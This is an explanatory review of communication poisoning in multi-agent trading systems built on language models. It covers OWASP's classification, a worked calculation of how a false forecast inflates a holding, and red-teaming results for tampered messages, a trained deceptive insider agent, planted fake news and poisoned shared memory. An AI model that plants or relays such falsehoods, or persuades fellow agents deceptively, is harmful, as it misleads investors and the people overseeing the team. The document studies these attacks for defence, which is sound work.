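# How false information in messages between AI agents corrupts their joint decisions

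## What does it mean to poison the communication between agents?

Communication poisoning is the deliberate insertion of false information into the messages AI agents send one another, to change their joint decision. An agent here is a program built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It reads messages and data, reasons in text, and then acts or reports to others. Several agents that exchange messages and produce one joint result form a multi-agent system. In an investment team, for example, one agent reads the news, another reads company accounts, and a third decides what to buy, usually without reading the news or the accounts itself. If the first agent's report contains a falsehood, the third can buy the wrong share even when its own reasoning is sound.

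### Why split a task among several agents

An agent differs from a chatbot mostly in what surrounds the language model. *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from the software-security body OWASP, describes a typical agent as one that plans its own steps, remembers earlier steps or sessions, and uses tools to browse the web, run calculations or call other software. Designers combine several such agents to handle more work or to bring specialists together. According to OWASP, the combined system adds messages between the agents and, optionally, an agent that coordinates the rest, but its architecture otherwise stays much the same.

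Specialisation is practical because each agent needs only the tools and reading matter for its own narrow job, and long conversations are a known weakness of these systems. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares an unstructured exchange among agents to a game of telephone, in which early details drop out or change as the text piles up. But dividing the work also makes the agents depend on one another, since each takes most of what it knows about the others' subjects from their reports.

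### The roles in a portfolio team

TradingAgents, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, copies the organisation of a trading firm. A decision passes through five stages:

1. Four analysts work at the same time. The fundamentals analyst reads financial statements, earnings reports and insider transactions. The sentiment analyst reads social media, the news analyst reads articles and government announcements, and the technical analyst computes indicators from past prices and trading volumes.
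2. Two researchers read the four reports and debate them, one arguing for the investment (the "bull") and one against (the "bear"). A facilitator agent sets the number of rounds, picks the view that prevailed and records it.
3. The trader weighs the reports and the outcome of the debate, decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and writes down its reasons.
4. The risk management team debates the trader's plan from three standpoints (risk-seeking, neutral and cautious) and adjusts it to the firm's limits.
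5. A fund manager, also an agent, approves the trade and executes it.

The analysts gather nearly all the outside information, and the later stages work mainly from the analysts' reports. The coordinator is the agent that reads those reports and forms the team's position. In TradingAgents, the researchers, their facilitator and the trader share that job.

The design is fairly typical of the field. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* that TradingAgents and three other published systems reduce to one pipeline, in which analysts pass information to coordinators, controllers enforce risk limits, and executors place the orders. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) likewise lists debating roles and hierarchies of managers and analysts among the common ways such systems imitate investment firms. Two design choices vary from team to team and considerably affect what a false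 message can do. One is the topology, the pattern of who sends messages to whom. The other is the aggregation, the rule that turns several opinions into one decision, such as an average, a vote or a coordinator's judgement.

Three months of test data cannot show whether TradingAgents makes money, but nothing about communication poisoning depends on whether it does. Xiao and colleagues tested the system on historical prices from January to March 2024, using 2024 models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview. They reported a gain of 26.62% on Apple, while simply holding the share lost 5.23%. The Sharpe ratio for Apple, which compares the average return with its variability, was 8.21. The team said its best ratio exceeded the range it had expected and attributed this to a period with few setbacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmarking study that found some financial papers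 tested over short, rising markets or let test data leak into training.

### What a message contains

Sua and colleagues define a message between trading agents as six fields: an identifier, the sender, the recipient, the type of message, the content and a time stamp. Their system delivers only messages of a recognised type, and an agent may read only those whose time stamp is not later than the current round, which keeps future information out of a historical test. Neither rule tests whether the content is true. No field records provenance, meaning where a claim first came from and who passed it on. The sender field names the analyst who wrote the report, but a reader can trace a claim to the original post or article only if the analyst included that source in the content.

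Xiao and colleagues print the reports that their TradingAgents analysts wrote on Apple for 19 November 2024. The social media analyst found no significant Reddit posts for the preceding week and said so in its report. It then worked from daily sentiment scores, including 0.5445 for 15 November and −0.201 for 12 November. It read the first as a sign of favourable news and the second as possibly the result of unfavourable news, without naming any news, and concluded that the trend was predominantly positive. A researcher agent further along therefore receives a measured number, a guess about its cause and an overall judgement, all in the same tone. No attacker was involved, but if someone had tampered with the score for 15 November, the analyst would presumably have guessed at a cause for the false score too.

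TradingAgents tries to protect its messages from accidental damage. The agents communicate mainly through structured reports in a shared record, taking what they need from it, and converse freely only in the debates. This should help against the telephone problem. It does much less against a falsehood that was in a report from the start, because the structured format preserves false statements as well as true ones.

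### Poisoning and the things it resembles

False information can enter the communication between agents in three ways. In source poisoning, an attacker puts false content into news, posts or data, and an agent reads it and reports it to the others in good faith. An attacker can also control or instruct one of the agents, which is then a compromised agent, while the others still treat it as a colleague. Finally, someone can alter a message on its way. A broad definition that covers all three is more useful here, because in each case the coordinator receives a false report from a colleague that looks like any other. A narrow definition would exclude source poisoning, since the agent's message is genuine and arrives intact.

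Prompt injection is the attack most similar to poisoning the communication between agents. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes it as manipulating a language model through crafted inputs that cause unintended actions, either directly or through external material that the model reads. Injected text typically works as an instruction that diverts the agent from its task, whereas an agent that receives a false fact continues its task with wrong information. For example, an analyst agent that lowers its forecast after reading an invented story about a lost contract is doing what its designer asked. A filter that looks for hidden commands is therefore a poor guard against false facts, since there may be no command to find. The two attacks can also occur together, and OWASP points out that agents lack a firm separation between data and instructions.

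Training-data poisoning happens earlier than communication poisoning. The attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and the damage remains in the model for every later task. Communication poisoning does not change the model, which should decide as before once the false message and any copies other agents have made are removed. OWASP similarly distinguishes its entry on communication poisoning, which concerns "transient and dynamic data", from static data poisoning. Memory poisoning falls between the two, because the falsehood enters an agent's stored notes and comes back in later sessions. A poisoned message can become a poisoned memory if the recipient saves it.

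In hallucination, a language model produces a false but plausible statement without any attacker, and other agents may accept it just as they would a planted one. OWASP gives the example of an agent that mistakes a suspicious financial transaction for a legitimate one, after which other agents validate the error and act on it. But OWASP's catalogue doesn't separate hallucination from poisoning consistently. Under "Cascading Hallucination Attacks" it also includes an attacker who feeds false exchange rates to trading agents, which is communication poisoning by the definition used here. The overlap is understandable, because the spread looks the same from inside the team whether the first error was accidental or deliberate. Intent matters more at the start, when an attacker can choose the claim, the moment and the agent most likely to pass it on.

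### An older problem

Researchers worried about false messages decades before language models existed. In distributed computing, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease gave the problem its best-known form in 1982 with the Byzantine generals, who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. The problem also arises in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. In 2020, Jan Blumenkamp and Amanda Prorok showed that a single self-interested agent could learn to send manipulative messages and so outperform a cooperative team. Language-model agents exchange sentences instead of the learned numerical signals used in that study, so their false messages can also give reasons and sound confident.

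### How OWASP classifies it

OWASP uses two names in two documents, with slightly different meanings. Its threat catalogue lists "Agent Communication Poisoning" (T12), in which attackers "manipulate communication channels between AI agents to spread false information", disrupt workflows or influence decisions. In one scenario, misleading information gradually steers a group decision. In another, the attacker forges messages to make it look as if the agents had already agreed. Others involve delayed messages or artificial disagreement, which can ruin a decision without any false statement about the world, so T12 is somewhat broader than the definition above.

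The second document, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, ranks the most critical risks and was published on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Its seventh entry, ASI07, is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". On a slide marked as a release candidate, Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, defines it as a "lack of encryption, authentication, or semantic validation" that lets attackers tamper with messages, replay old ones or manipulate the agents' goals. ASI07 describes the missing protection that makes the attack in T12 possible.

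In the portfolio team, encryption and authentication establish that a report came from the news analyst and that nobody changed it on the way. They can't detect the error when the news analyst treats a planted story as true and reports it. Of the protections in the ASI07 definition, only semantic validation, a check on what the message means, could catch that. Other entries in the Top 10 cover related parts of the problem. ASI06 covers false knowledge in an agent's memory or working context, ASI08 covers the spread of a single fault through connected agents, and ASI10 covers compromised agents.

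The inclusion of such attacks in the OWASP list, as ASI07, is weak evidence about how often they occur. In the post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say that the ten entries reflect real experience, and they give a named example for most. For ASI07, they write only that spoofed messages had misdirected "entire clusters" of agents, and they name no incident.

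### Attack success rates and clean runs

Many experiments on these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack produced its intended result. Each study defines "attempt" and "intended result" for itself, so rates from different studies may not be comparable. For example, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) collects success rates for the language models that financial agents run on, taken from prompt-injection tests and from jailbreak benchmarks, which measure how often a model can be made to break its safety rules. These rates don't directly estimate how often a false report would change a team's portfolio.

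Even a well-defined success rate has to be compared with a clean run, meaning the same task without the false information. Suppose an attacker wants a team of agents to sell Apple stock, and the team sells on 40 of 100 trading days, a success rate of 40%. If the team also sells on 38 of those 100 days in the clean run, the attack has made a net difference of two days. If it sells on only five, the difference is 35. One clean run can also mislead by chance, because the same language model may answer the same question differently on a second try.

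Sua and colleagues measure how much an attack changes the results instead of reporting a success rate. They run their trading team with and without planted social media posts, subtract the clean result from the attacked one, and average the differences over five runs. They do this for returns, risk and the agents' forecasts, and call the average difference in forecasts the belief signal shift. A negative value means that the attack made the forecasts more pessimistic. This measure captures changes in forecasts that never affected a trade, which a yes-or-no count of successes would miss. But because the differences keep their signs, an attack that raised forecasts on one day and lowered them equally on the next would score zero.

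One of the simulated attackers in the same study planted posts whose mood, optimistic or pessimistic, was random, so that they pushed in no particular direction. The analysts' forecasts still rose, by 0.077 when 15% of the posts that the social analyst read were planted and by 0.280 when 75% were. The Sharpe ratio was higher than in the clean run at every level of planting, by between 0.36 and 2.04. The test covered only one share over one month, November 2021, with GPT-4o-mini, and the Sharpe ratio varies widely over so short a period. Still, a gap between an attacked run and a clean one can come partly from the extra posts themselves, whatever they claim. A directed attack therefore has to have a larger effect than random posts before anyone can attribute the result to its false story.

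## How does one false message become a wrong investment?

This example uses invented numbers to show how a falsehood in one analyst's report changes the size of a holding, and what the change costs. Suppose a team has $1 million to divide between one company's stock and cash. Three analysts send estimates to a coordinator, which uses a fixed formula to decide how much of the stock to hold. Few real coordinators work this way, but a formula lets the reader check every step by hand.

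### The calculation without a lie

Each analyst estimates how much the share will return over the coming year, above what cash would earn. The market analyst expects 4%, the news analyst 3% and the fundamentals analyst 5%. The coordinator takes the average, 4%, and applies this rule:

**w = μ / (γσ²)**

The result, w, is the fraction of the portfolio to hold in the share. The expected excess return, μ (mu), is the average of 4%, or 0.04. Volatility, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of the share's yearly returns, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. Here it is 20%, so σ² is 0.04. The investor's aversion to risk, γ (gamma), is set at 4, and doubling it would halve the fraction held in the share.

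The denominator is therefore 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, and w is 0.04 / 0.16 = 25%. The team puts $250,000 in the share and keeps the rest in cash.

### Where the rule comes from

The economist Robert Merton derived the formula in 1969. *Merton Share Derivations* (2024), a note from the investment manager Elm Wealth, lists his assumptions: the share price moves randomly with constant volatility, the interest rate on cash never changes, the investor adjusts the holding continuously, and the investor is equally averse to a given percentage loss at every level of wealth. Elm Wealth calls some of these assumptions unrealistic but still recommends the formula as a rule of thumb.

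There is a shorter route to the same formula, which Whelan (2026), in *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, describes as the simplest of the traditional derivations. For a single share, the investor chooses w to make this quantity as large as possible:

**wμ − ½γσ²w²**

The first term is the return the holding is expected to add, and the second is a penalty for its risk. The return grows in proportion to the holding, while the penalty grows with the square of the holding, so a small holding is worth having. Beyond some point, another dollar in the share adds more penalty than return. That point is where μ = γσ²w, which rearranges to the rule above.

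The rule divides by volatility squared (the variance) rather than by volatility, and Elm Wealth explains why by comparing time horizons. If each year's return is independent of the last, the expected return and the variance both grow in proportion to time, but volatility grows only with the square root of time. Dividing by the variance therefore gives a ten-year investor the same holding as a one-year investor, as Merton's assumptions require, whereas dividing by volatility would make the holding depend on the time horizon.

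### A false return

If the news analyst reports 12% instead of 3%, the average of 4%, 12% and 5% is 7%, and w becomes 0.07 / 0.16, or about 44%. The result is the same whether the false figure came from a planted article, a compromised analyst or an altered message.

Averaging diluted the nine-point exaggeration, which raised the average by only three points. But each point on the average adds 6.25 percentage points of the portfolio to the holding, so the holding grows by 18.75 percentage points, to $437,500.

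So far the fundamentals analyst has worked alone. Suppose instead that it reads the news report first, finds the story credible and raises its estimate from 5% to 9%. The coordinator now receives two wrong reports, although the attacker falsified only one. The average rises to 8.33% and w is about 52%.

The lie has also become harder to spot. In the first version, 12% was far above the estimates of 4% and 5%, and a careful coordinator might have questioned it. In the second, the news and fundamentals analysts seem to agree that the share is a bargain, so the market analyst, who is right, looks like the outlier.

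### A false volatility

An attacker could also leave all three return estimates true and falsify only the volatility, from 20% to 14%. Then σ² falls from 0.04 to 0.0196, and w is 0.04 / (4 × 0.0196), or about 51%. Cutting the volatility by less than a third doubles the holding because the rule divides by the square of volatility. To reach 51% through the news report alone, the attacker would have to raise its return estimate to about 15.5%, more than five times the honest figure.

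Part of this difference arises because the team averages three return estimates but relies on a single volatility estimate. If three agents had each estimated volatility, one false estimate of 14% would have lowered the average to 18% and raised the holding to only 31%.

Expected return is usually a more dangerous input than volatility. Fonseca (2026), in *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio*, reviews the research on optimised portfolios and reports that errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in covariances, which describe how assets vary separately and together. Expected returns are also notoriously hard to estimate. That research deals with honest mistakes, but the difficulty of estimating returns probably helps an attacker too. Anyone with a year of past prices can compute the share's recent volatility and see that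 14% looks wrong, but no price record can settle whether the share will return 4% or 12% next year.

### What a risk manager can do

Suppose the team adds a risk manager that allows no more than 50% of the portfolio in the share. It passes the 44% position without comment because it is within the limit. It trims the 52% position to 50%, and does the same to the 51% position that came from the false volatility.

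The limit prevents any false report, however extreme, from putting more than half the money in the share. But trimming the position doesn't reveal why it was too large, since an honest team with optimistic forecasts could also have proposed 52%. The false 12% stays in the team's records, and the holding is still twice what it should be.

An upper limit also doesn't prevent harm from a pessimistic lie. If the news analyst reported −9%, the average would be zero and the team would sell its whole holding, which the rules would allow.

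A false volatility figure that enlarges a position also loosens the risk limit if the limit applies to the portfolio's volatility rather than the size of the holding. Suppose the risk manager caps portfolio volatility at 10%. A portfolio with a fraction w in the share and the rest in cash has a volatility of wσ, where σ is the share's volatility. The cap therefore allows at most 50% in the share at the true volatility of 20%, but 71% at the false figure of 14%.

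In many published designs, the risk manager is a language-model agent that gives an opinion, which may be weaker than a fixed limit. In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to test a team with and without such an agent on three technology shares in the first quarter of 2024. The agent did not consistently improve returns or risk control, and they dropped it from their later experiments. But they tested ordinary trading, and an agent that adds little there might still object to an extreme position.

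### Pricing the error

The cost of holding the wrong amount, as a fraction of wealth per year, is:

**½γσ²(Δw)²**

Here Δw is the gap between the actual holding and the right one. The formula comes from taking the quantity the investor was trying to maximise and subtracting its value at the wrong holding from its value at the right one. The σ is always the true volatility, even when the lie was about volatility, because the lie doesn't change how risky the share is.

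The 44% position has a gap of 18.75 percentage points, which costs ½ × 4 × 0.04 × 0.1875², or about 0.28% of wealth a year. The 52% position costs about 0.59%. The table shows all the cases, with returns and volatilities calculated from the true figures.

| Case | Share of portfolio | Expected return above cash | Portfolio volatility | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false information | 25% | 1.00% | 5.00% | 0 |
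| False news report | 44% | 1.75% | 8.75% | 0.28% |
| False news report, fundamentals analyst follows it | 52% | 2.08% | 10.42% | 0.59% |
| The same, after the 50% limit | 50% | 2.00% | 10.00% | 0.50% |
| False volatility, no limit | 51% | 2.04% | 10.20% | 0.54% |

On $1 million, 0.28% is about $2,800 a year, roughly the most this investor should be willing to pay for the right holding instead of the wrong one. The pessimistic lie costs 0.50%, the same as the trimmed position, because holding nothing is also 25 points away from the right holding.

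*Dynamic Asset Allocation with Time-Varying Investment Opportunities* (Munk and Nielsen, 2007) derives a more general version for several assets and changing markets. The loss is defined as the extra starting wealth an investor would need to make up for a poor strategy. In one case, an investor with a risk aversion of 6 holds ten percentage points too much or too little of a share with 20% volatility for 20 years. The loss is 2.40% of wealth, or 0.12% a year. The same error in a bond costs only 0.13% over the 20 years, because the bond's price moves much less.

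Munk and Nielsen's formula includes the volatilities and covariances of the assets but not their expected returns, so an error of a given size costs the same whether the share is a good investment or a mediocre one. They also conclude that slightly wrong estimates do little harm, provided the holding does not end up too far from the right one.

That conclusion follows from the square in the formula. Doubling the error quadruples the loss, so small errors do little harm and large ones do a lot. Fonseca proves that the same quadratic relationship holds exactly for the minimum-variance portfolio, the mix of assets with the lowest possible variance, which requires no return forecasts. The extra variance from wrong weights depends only on the squares and products of the errors.

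This makes repetition costly for a team of agents. When the fundamentals analyst followed the news report, it added only about eight points to an error of almost 19, but the cost rose from 0.28% to 0.59%. The repetition therefore added slightly more to the cost than the original lie had.

### Why the cost need not look like a loss

The wrong positions in the table have higher expected returns than the right one. With 44% in the share, the portfolio should earn 1.75% above cash in an average year, compared to 1.00% with the correct 25%. Someone who looked only at returns would conclude that the attack had helped the investor.

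The larger holding harms the investor because it adds more risk than its extra return compensates for. The portfolio's volatility rises from 5% to 8.75%, and at a risk aversion of 4 the investor would need an extra 1.03 points of return to accept that increase. The larger holding offers only 0.75 points, and the 0.28-point shortfall is the cost in the table.

At 50% of the portfolio, twice the right amount, the 2.00% risk penalty cancels the 2.00% expected return, so the investor would be just as well off holding only cash. The untrimmed 52% position is slightly worse than cash, even though it has the highest expected return in the table.

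The wrong investment may not show up in the accounts as a loss. If yearly returns follow a bell curve with the example's true figures, the share beats cash in about 58% of years, and in each of those years the deceived team earns more than an honest team would have. In a year when the share trails cash by 20 percentage points, the deceived team falls $87,500 behind cash, while an honest team would have fallen $50,000 behind. The larger shortfall is still weak evidence of a wrong decision, because the honest team would also have done badly, and it can take many years of results to tell the two positions apart.

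### What the example leaves out

The formula is only an approximation when the investor can't adjust the holding continuously. Whelan shows that for an investor who chooses once and then waits, the formula gives too large a holding of the share, and the error grows as the expected return rises. With a volatility of 20%, a risk aversion of 3 and an expected excess return of 5%, it gives a holding of 41.7% of the investor's wealth instead of 39.2%. At an expected excess return of 20%, it gives 166.7%, which means borrowing to invest, instead of 83.3%.

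Whelan's correction would therefore reduce the attack's effect. If cash earns nothing, the honest holding in the example becomes 24%, and the two wrong positions fall from 44% to 39% and from 52% to 44%. The lie still moves a large part of the portfolio, but the risk manager would now approve both wrong positions because neither reaches 50%.

The bigger simplification is using an average as the coordinator. In most of the published teams, a language model reads the reports and writes a judgement, as the trader does in TradingAgents, so a one-point change in forecast return doesn't shift the portfolio by a fixed amount. Unlike an average, such a coordinator might dismiss 12% as implausible, or be swayed by a good story attached to the number. Li and colleagues found that the intermediate decisions of language-model traders often differed sharply from the final action and converged with it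 only at the last stage. In a team like that, the same false report might change nothing on one day and turn a "hold" into a "buy" on another.

Some teams do use a fixed rule. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary software combines the agents' reports. The software uses only certain fields, such as a score, so a written explanation cannot change the portfolio, however convincing it is. It picks ten stocks by their recent price gains and caps each at 25% of the portfolio, and the news agent's score adjusts the weights only slightly. In a replay of March to August 2026, switching on the news agent did not change which stocks were selected, and it moved no stock's weight by more than 0.09 percentage points. The account the team ran during that period, with simulated money, used automatic substitutes for the agents' reports, so the evidence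 on the agents comes from replays.

The agent that assesses the wider economy has more influence in that system. The software averages the agent's score, out of 100, with a computed one and uses the result to set the cash reserve. The reserve is 20% of the portfolio if the average is below 45, 10% from 45, 5% from 60 and zero from 75. Suppose the computed score is 58 and the agent's honest score is 60. The average is 59, so the reserve is 10%. A false score of 64 would raise the average to 61 and move 5% of the portfolio from cash into shares. If the computed score were 48, the same false score would leave the reserve at 10%.

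## By what routes can false information enter the conversation?

An attacker can alter a message in transit, control one of the agents, plant a falsehood in a source that an agent reads, or corrupt a memory that several agents share. The route determines what access the attacker needs and what the other agents could notice. In the worked example, a false forecast of 12% costs the investor the same amount however it reaches the coordinator.

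### A message altered in transit

Suppose the news analyst writes 3% and an attacker changes it to 12% before the coordinator reads it. The attacker has to be able to intercept and change messages between the two agents but doesn't have to control either of them. This attack is most plausible when the agents run on different servers and exchange messages over a network. If the whole team runs inside one program, the attacker would probably have to break into that program.

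*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin et al., 2025) tested an attack of this kind, called Agent-in-the-Middle. A language model outside the team intercepted the messages addressed to one agent, the victim, and sent the victim text of its own. The attacker had information about the team's task, but not about which models the agents used or which agents talked to each other. It could not tamper with the other agents or their messages to one another. The attack reached the rest of the team only through messages that the victim itself wrote.

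The teams ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and either answered exam questions or wrote short programs. In one test, the attacker tried to make the team shift its answer four letters along the alphabet, so that A became E. On biology questions, in teams of three agents built with the AutoGen toolkit, this worked 93.1% of the time when the agents formed a chain and 43.9% of the time when they all talked to one another.

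In the chain, the last agent heard only from the victim and then gave the team's answer. In the fully connected team, the honest agents could challenge the altered answer, and a separate judge read the whole discussion before deciding. That protection seems to depend on an honest agent speaking after the victim. When the victim spoke last instead of second, the attack's success rate in the fully connected team rose to 95.3%.

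The 43.9% figure is uncertain because He et al. appear to be inconsistent about which model ran the attacker. They say GPT-4o ran both the attacker and the team unless otherwise noted, but their comparison of models gives 43.9% for an attacker running on the older GPT-3.5-turbo and 57.9% for one running on GPT-4o. The chain is the more vulnerable structure with either figure.

Many of these attacks did not involve a false fact. The exam questions offered only the options A to D, so a team that answered E had not necessarily accepted a false claim about biology. Other attacks made the team refuse its task, or give a program an extra function that scanned the names of the user's files. Refusals were easier to produce than altered answers, and the fully connected team refused 94.9% of the same biology questions. The experiments show that an attacker who reaches one agent's messages can often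 control what the whole team produces, though not how often a team would accept a plausible but false earnings figure.

The victim's job also limits what the attacker can do. He et al. attacked ChatDev, a published team of agents that writes software, and never succeeded when the victim was the chief executive or the product officer. When the victim was the technology officer or the programmer, the success rate was between 45% and 69%. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase of the work, and only the technology officer and the programmer help write the code. By the same logic, an analyst that may report only a score should give an attacker fewer options than one that writes freely.

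Later work has extended the idea to tampering spread over several rounds of conversation.

### A compromised agent

An attacker who controls one of the agents can send false information without intercepting any messages. For example, an investment firm might rent its news analyst agent from an outside supplier that turns out to be dishonest. The other agents would then receive false reports genuinely sent by the agent that normally analyzes the news.

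Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, placed one such insider among three honest agents. Like any other member, it could only read the messages visible to it, send its own and declare a decision. But it had a lot of information about the honest agents, including their instructions and their behaviour in earlier sessions. The researchers used about 3,000 recorded debates to train a model that imitated the honest agents, and the insider practised mainly on that model.

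In one experiment, the agents started at random whole-number positions from 0 to 20, and the honest ones had ten rounds to gather at a single position. They succeeded in 46% of games without an attack and in 14% with the trained insider. A much cruder insider that announced random positions cut the rate to 30%, and another that always took the end of the range farthest from the others cut it to 24%. About two thirds of the drop therefore required no skill at persuasion, since a member that refuses to cooperate can block an agreement on its own.

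The second experiment depended more on persuasion. The agents debated multiple-choice exam questions for three rounds while the insider argued for a particular wrong answer. Only the honest agents' final answers counted in the vote, so the insider could win only by changing their minds. Their accuracy fell from 69% to 25% when the insider had been trained and could plan its messages, but only to 61% when an insider running on the same language model had neither advantage.

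Ju and colleagues also had a language model read each debate and try to name the insider. It named the right agent in only 13% of debates. It still accused an agent in 20.5% of debates without an attack.

In the number game, the attack had no effect when the honest agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, one of six models tested, or when the insider could talk to only one other agent. Neither task involved trading, where a compromised analyst may be harder to resist than these results suggest. A debater can rework an exam question, but a coordinator that never reads the news can't directly check the news analyst's claims, though it would still have the other analysts' reports.

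### A poisoned source, reported in good faith

An attacker can also publish false information that one of the team's analyst agents will read and pass on, without tampering with any agent or message. The other agents then receive a genuine message from an agent that hasn't been compromised. Most trading experiments don't test this step, because they use a single agent that reads the news and trades on it alone.

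Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, assumed the weakest attacker they could define, someone who can only post text in public. In their main test, one agent running on GPT-4o-mini decided whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US stocks. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the action or the number of shares from the decision the agent made without the attack. False information succeeded in 61.7% of 3,750 runs, while injected instructions succeeded in 13.8% of 3,000 runs.

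The gap supports the distinction between communication poisoning and prompt injection. An agent with a fixed trading policy tends to resist orders to abandon it, but a false news report is the kind of input the agent uses to carry out that policy.

Chance doesn't explain the 61.7%, because Wang and Saxena repeated the clean decisions 150 times and none of them changed. They acknowledge that this check doesn't rule out an effect from adding any block of text, whatever it claims. Sua and colleagues found that posts with no consistent direction also moved their team's forecasts. But another test suggests that extra text was not enough. Wang and Saxena took one of the two false reports that had changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run, and kept its claim but removed its outward signs of credibility. Its success rate on the stock they tested fell from 100% to zero.

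A single false report was enough to mislead the agent, even in a crowded feed. For three stocks, Wang and Saxena added as many as 240 other headlines to a feed containing one false report, and the report still succeeded every time. The added headlines were artificial and concerned the wider market, so none contradicted the report. Using a better model gave only partial protection. Across five of the strongest attacks, the success rate was 65% for GPT-4o-mini, 44% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-5.

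*Fake News, Real Crashes* also tests teams of agents, using eight stocks and five false stories. The single agent changed its action in 75% of runs. The rate was 28% for a chain of three agents, 9% for a team whose three analysts reported to an aggregator that advised the trader, and 74% for a team that debated. In every run, words from the false story reappeared in the output of at least one agent before the trader, so the planted material reached the team's internal messages even when the trader did not act on it. This does not show that the analysts believed the story, because a report that mentioned it only to doubt it would also have counted.

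Two other studies tested poisoned material on trading teams. Sua and colleagues planted social media posts. According to Wang and Saxena, *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* matched a different attack to each of four roles.

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a single agent that traded Bitcoin over 60 days in March and April 2023. Each day, they added altered versions of real news items to the pool of items the agent retrieved from. These planted items made up 69.00% of what the agent retrieved, and its decisions differed from those in a run without them on 16 of the 60 days (26.67%).

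Exposing an agent to false information evidently does not always influence its decisions. Even when more than two thirds of what it read was false, the agent made the same decision as before on nearly three days out of four. A rival method of generating fake news reached a higher exposure, 73%, but changed only 15% of decisions.

AutoRedTrader's attacker could do more than post false news. It also altered the agent's instructions to encourage a bias such as overconfidence, and it used the agent's results to learn which changes had worked. The attack's success rate was 23.33% without the altered instructions and 21.67% without the feedback. The false news therefore seems to account for most of the attack's success, although Liu and colleagues did not report a test that removed both at once.

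The attack reduced the agent's gain only slightly, from 23.50% in the clean run to 22.27%. Three rival methods changed fewer decisions and left the agent with gains of 40% to 53%. The market rose during the test, and wrong decisions can be profitable in a rising market.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured returns instead of success rates. It tested an adaptive agent, which chose its own tools and next steps, and a procedural agent, which followed a fixed sequence. Neither was a team of agents in conversation. Both traded about 100 stocks over one month of historical prices. Real news raised the adaptive agent's return from 7.81% without news to 11.59%, and fake news about selected stocks lowered it to 5.26%.

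The procedural agent earned 5.83% with fake news, which Yan and colleagues describe as close to the clean baseline. But in their other tests, the same kind of agent earned only 0.91% and 0.99% in clean runs. Without a matching clean run, it isn't clear whether the fake news helped the agent, harmed it or made no difference.

*TradeTrap* also includes a case on the border between a poisoned source and a message altered in transit. The attacker took over the software that fetched prices and posts for the adaptive agent. The software then reported that Apple had fallen to $100 and Microsoft to $200, drops of about 60%, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day, the reported prices recovered and the agent sold everything. On the third day, it did nothing, wrongly believing that it still held nine Apple shares. If the agent had passed the false prices to other agents,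 it would have done so in good faith, even though the original market data was accurate.

### Corrupted shared memory

The agents in TradingAgents take most of what they need from a shared record, and many systems also keep a memory that outlasts the task. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending such memories, describes how they usually work. The system saves entries from nearly every interaction. When a new question arrives, it finds the most similar saved entries and gives them to the language model with the question. An agent can therefore read a false entry without anyone sending it at that moment, and the entry looks like part of the team's own experience.

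*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a false entry can travel between agents. One agent writes a note, the system moves it into the shared store, and another agent retrieves it several rounds later. The two agents may never have exchanged a message, so a log of the team's conversations would not show the connection. The attacker in the study controls one or a few agents, or can write directly into a store it has access to.

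An attacker may only need to change something that an honest agent reads. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for memory poisoning, the attacker does only this, and the system then saves the changed content with the record of the session. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) also distinguishes a malicious agent that writes false information into shared memory from an honest agent that stores bad outside data as if it were reliable. When several customers share one memory store, an ordinary customer's session might be enough to introduce false information, since *SMSR* notes that one user's interactions can affect the answers everyone else receives.

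False information can enter the conversation directly through shared memory, or it can arrive by another route and then be stored there. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve more readily were easier to exploit. This is awkward for designers, because a memory is useful when agents save information to it and retrieve it later.

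Yan and colleagues tested direct tampering, which requires access inside the operator's system. They added fake trades to the file where an agent looked up its holdings. The adaptive agent's return for the month fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the procedural agent's fell from 0.99% to −0.17%.

A separate test left the stored records alone but falsified the answer an agent received when it checked its position. The procedural agent was always told it held a certain stock, so it kept selling. It built up a large bet against the stock while the market rose, and lost 61% of its money. The adaptive agent was always told it held none, so it kept buying, and its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83% while its portfolio became more concentrated. Each agent worked alone, but if a team relied on the same record, every member that consulted it would presumably start from the same error.

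### Access and success rates

An attacker needs the least access to poison a source, since a public account can be enough. Corrupting shared memory comes next, if the attacker relies on an honest agent to save the false information it has read. Altering messages is third, because it requires access to the channel between agents. Using a compromised agent is fourth, because it requires control of a team member, and the attack that Ju and colleagues tested also required transcripts and training. The third and fourth routes could easily switch places in a team that runs on one secure machine but rents an analyst from outside. Editing stored records directly probably needs the most access, because the attacker must already be inside the operator's system.

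The main results show why comparing this ranking with the success rates does not identify the most dangerous route.

| Study | Target | What the attacker could change | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Chain of three agents, biology questions | Messages to one agent | Answer letter shifted as intended | 93.1% |
| Ju and colleagues | Three honest agents, exam questions | One extra member's messages and answers | Honest agents' accuracy | 69% to 25% |
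| Wang and Saxena | One trading agent | Public posts | Any change in action or quantity | 61.7% |
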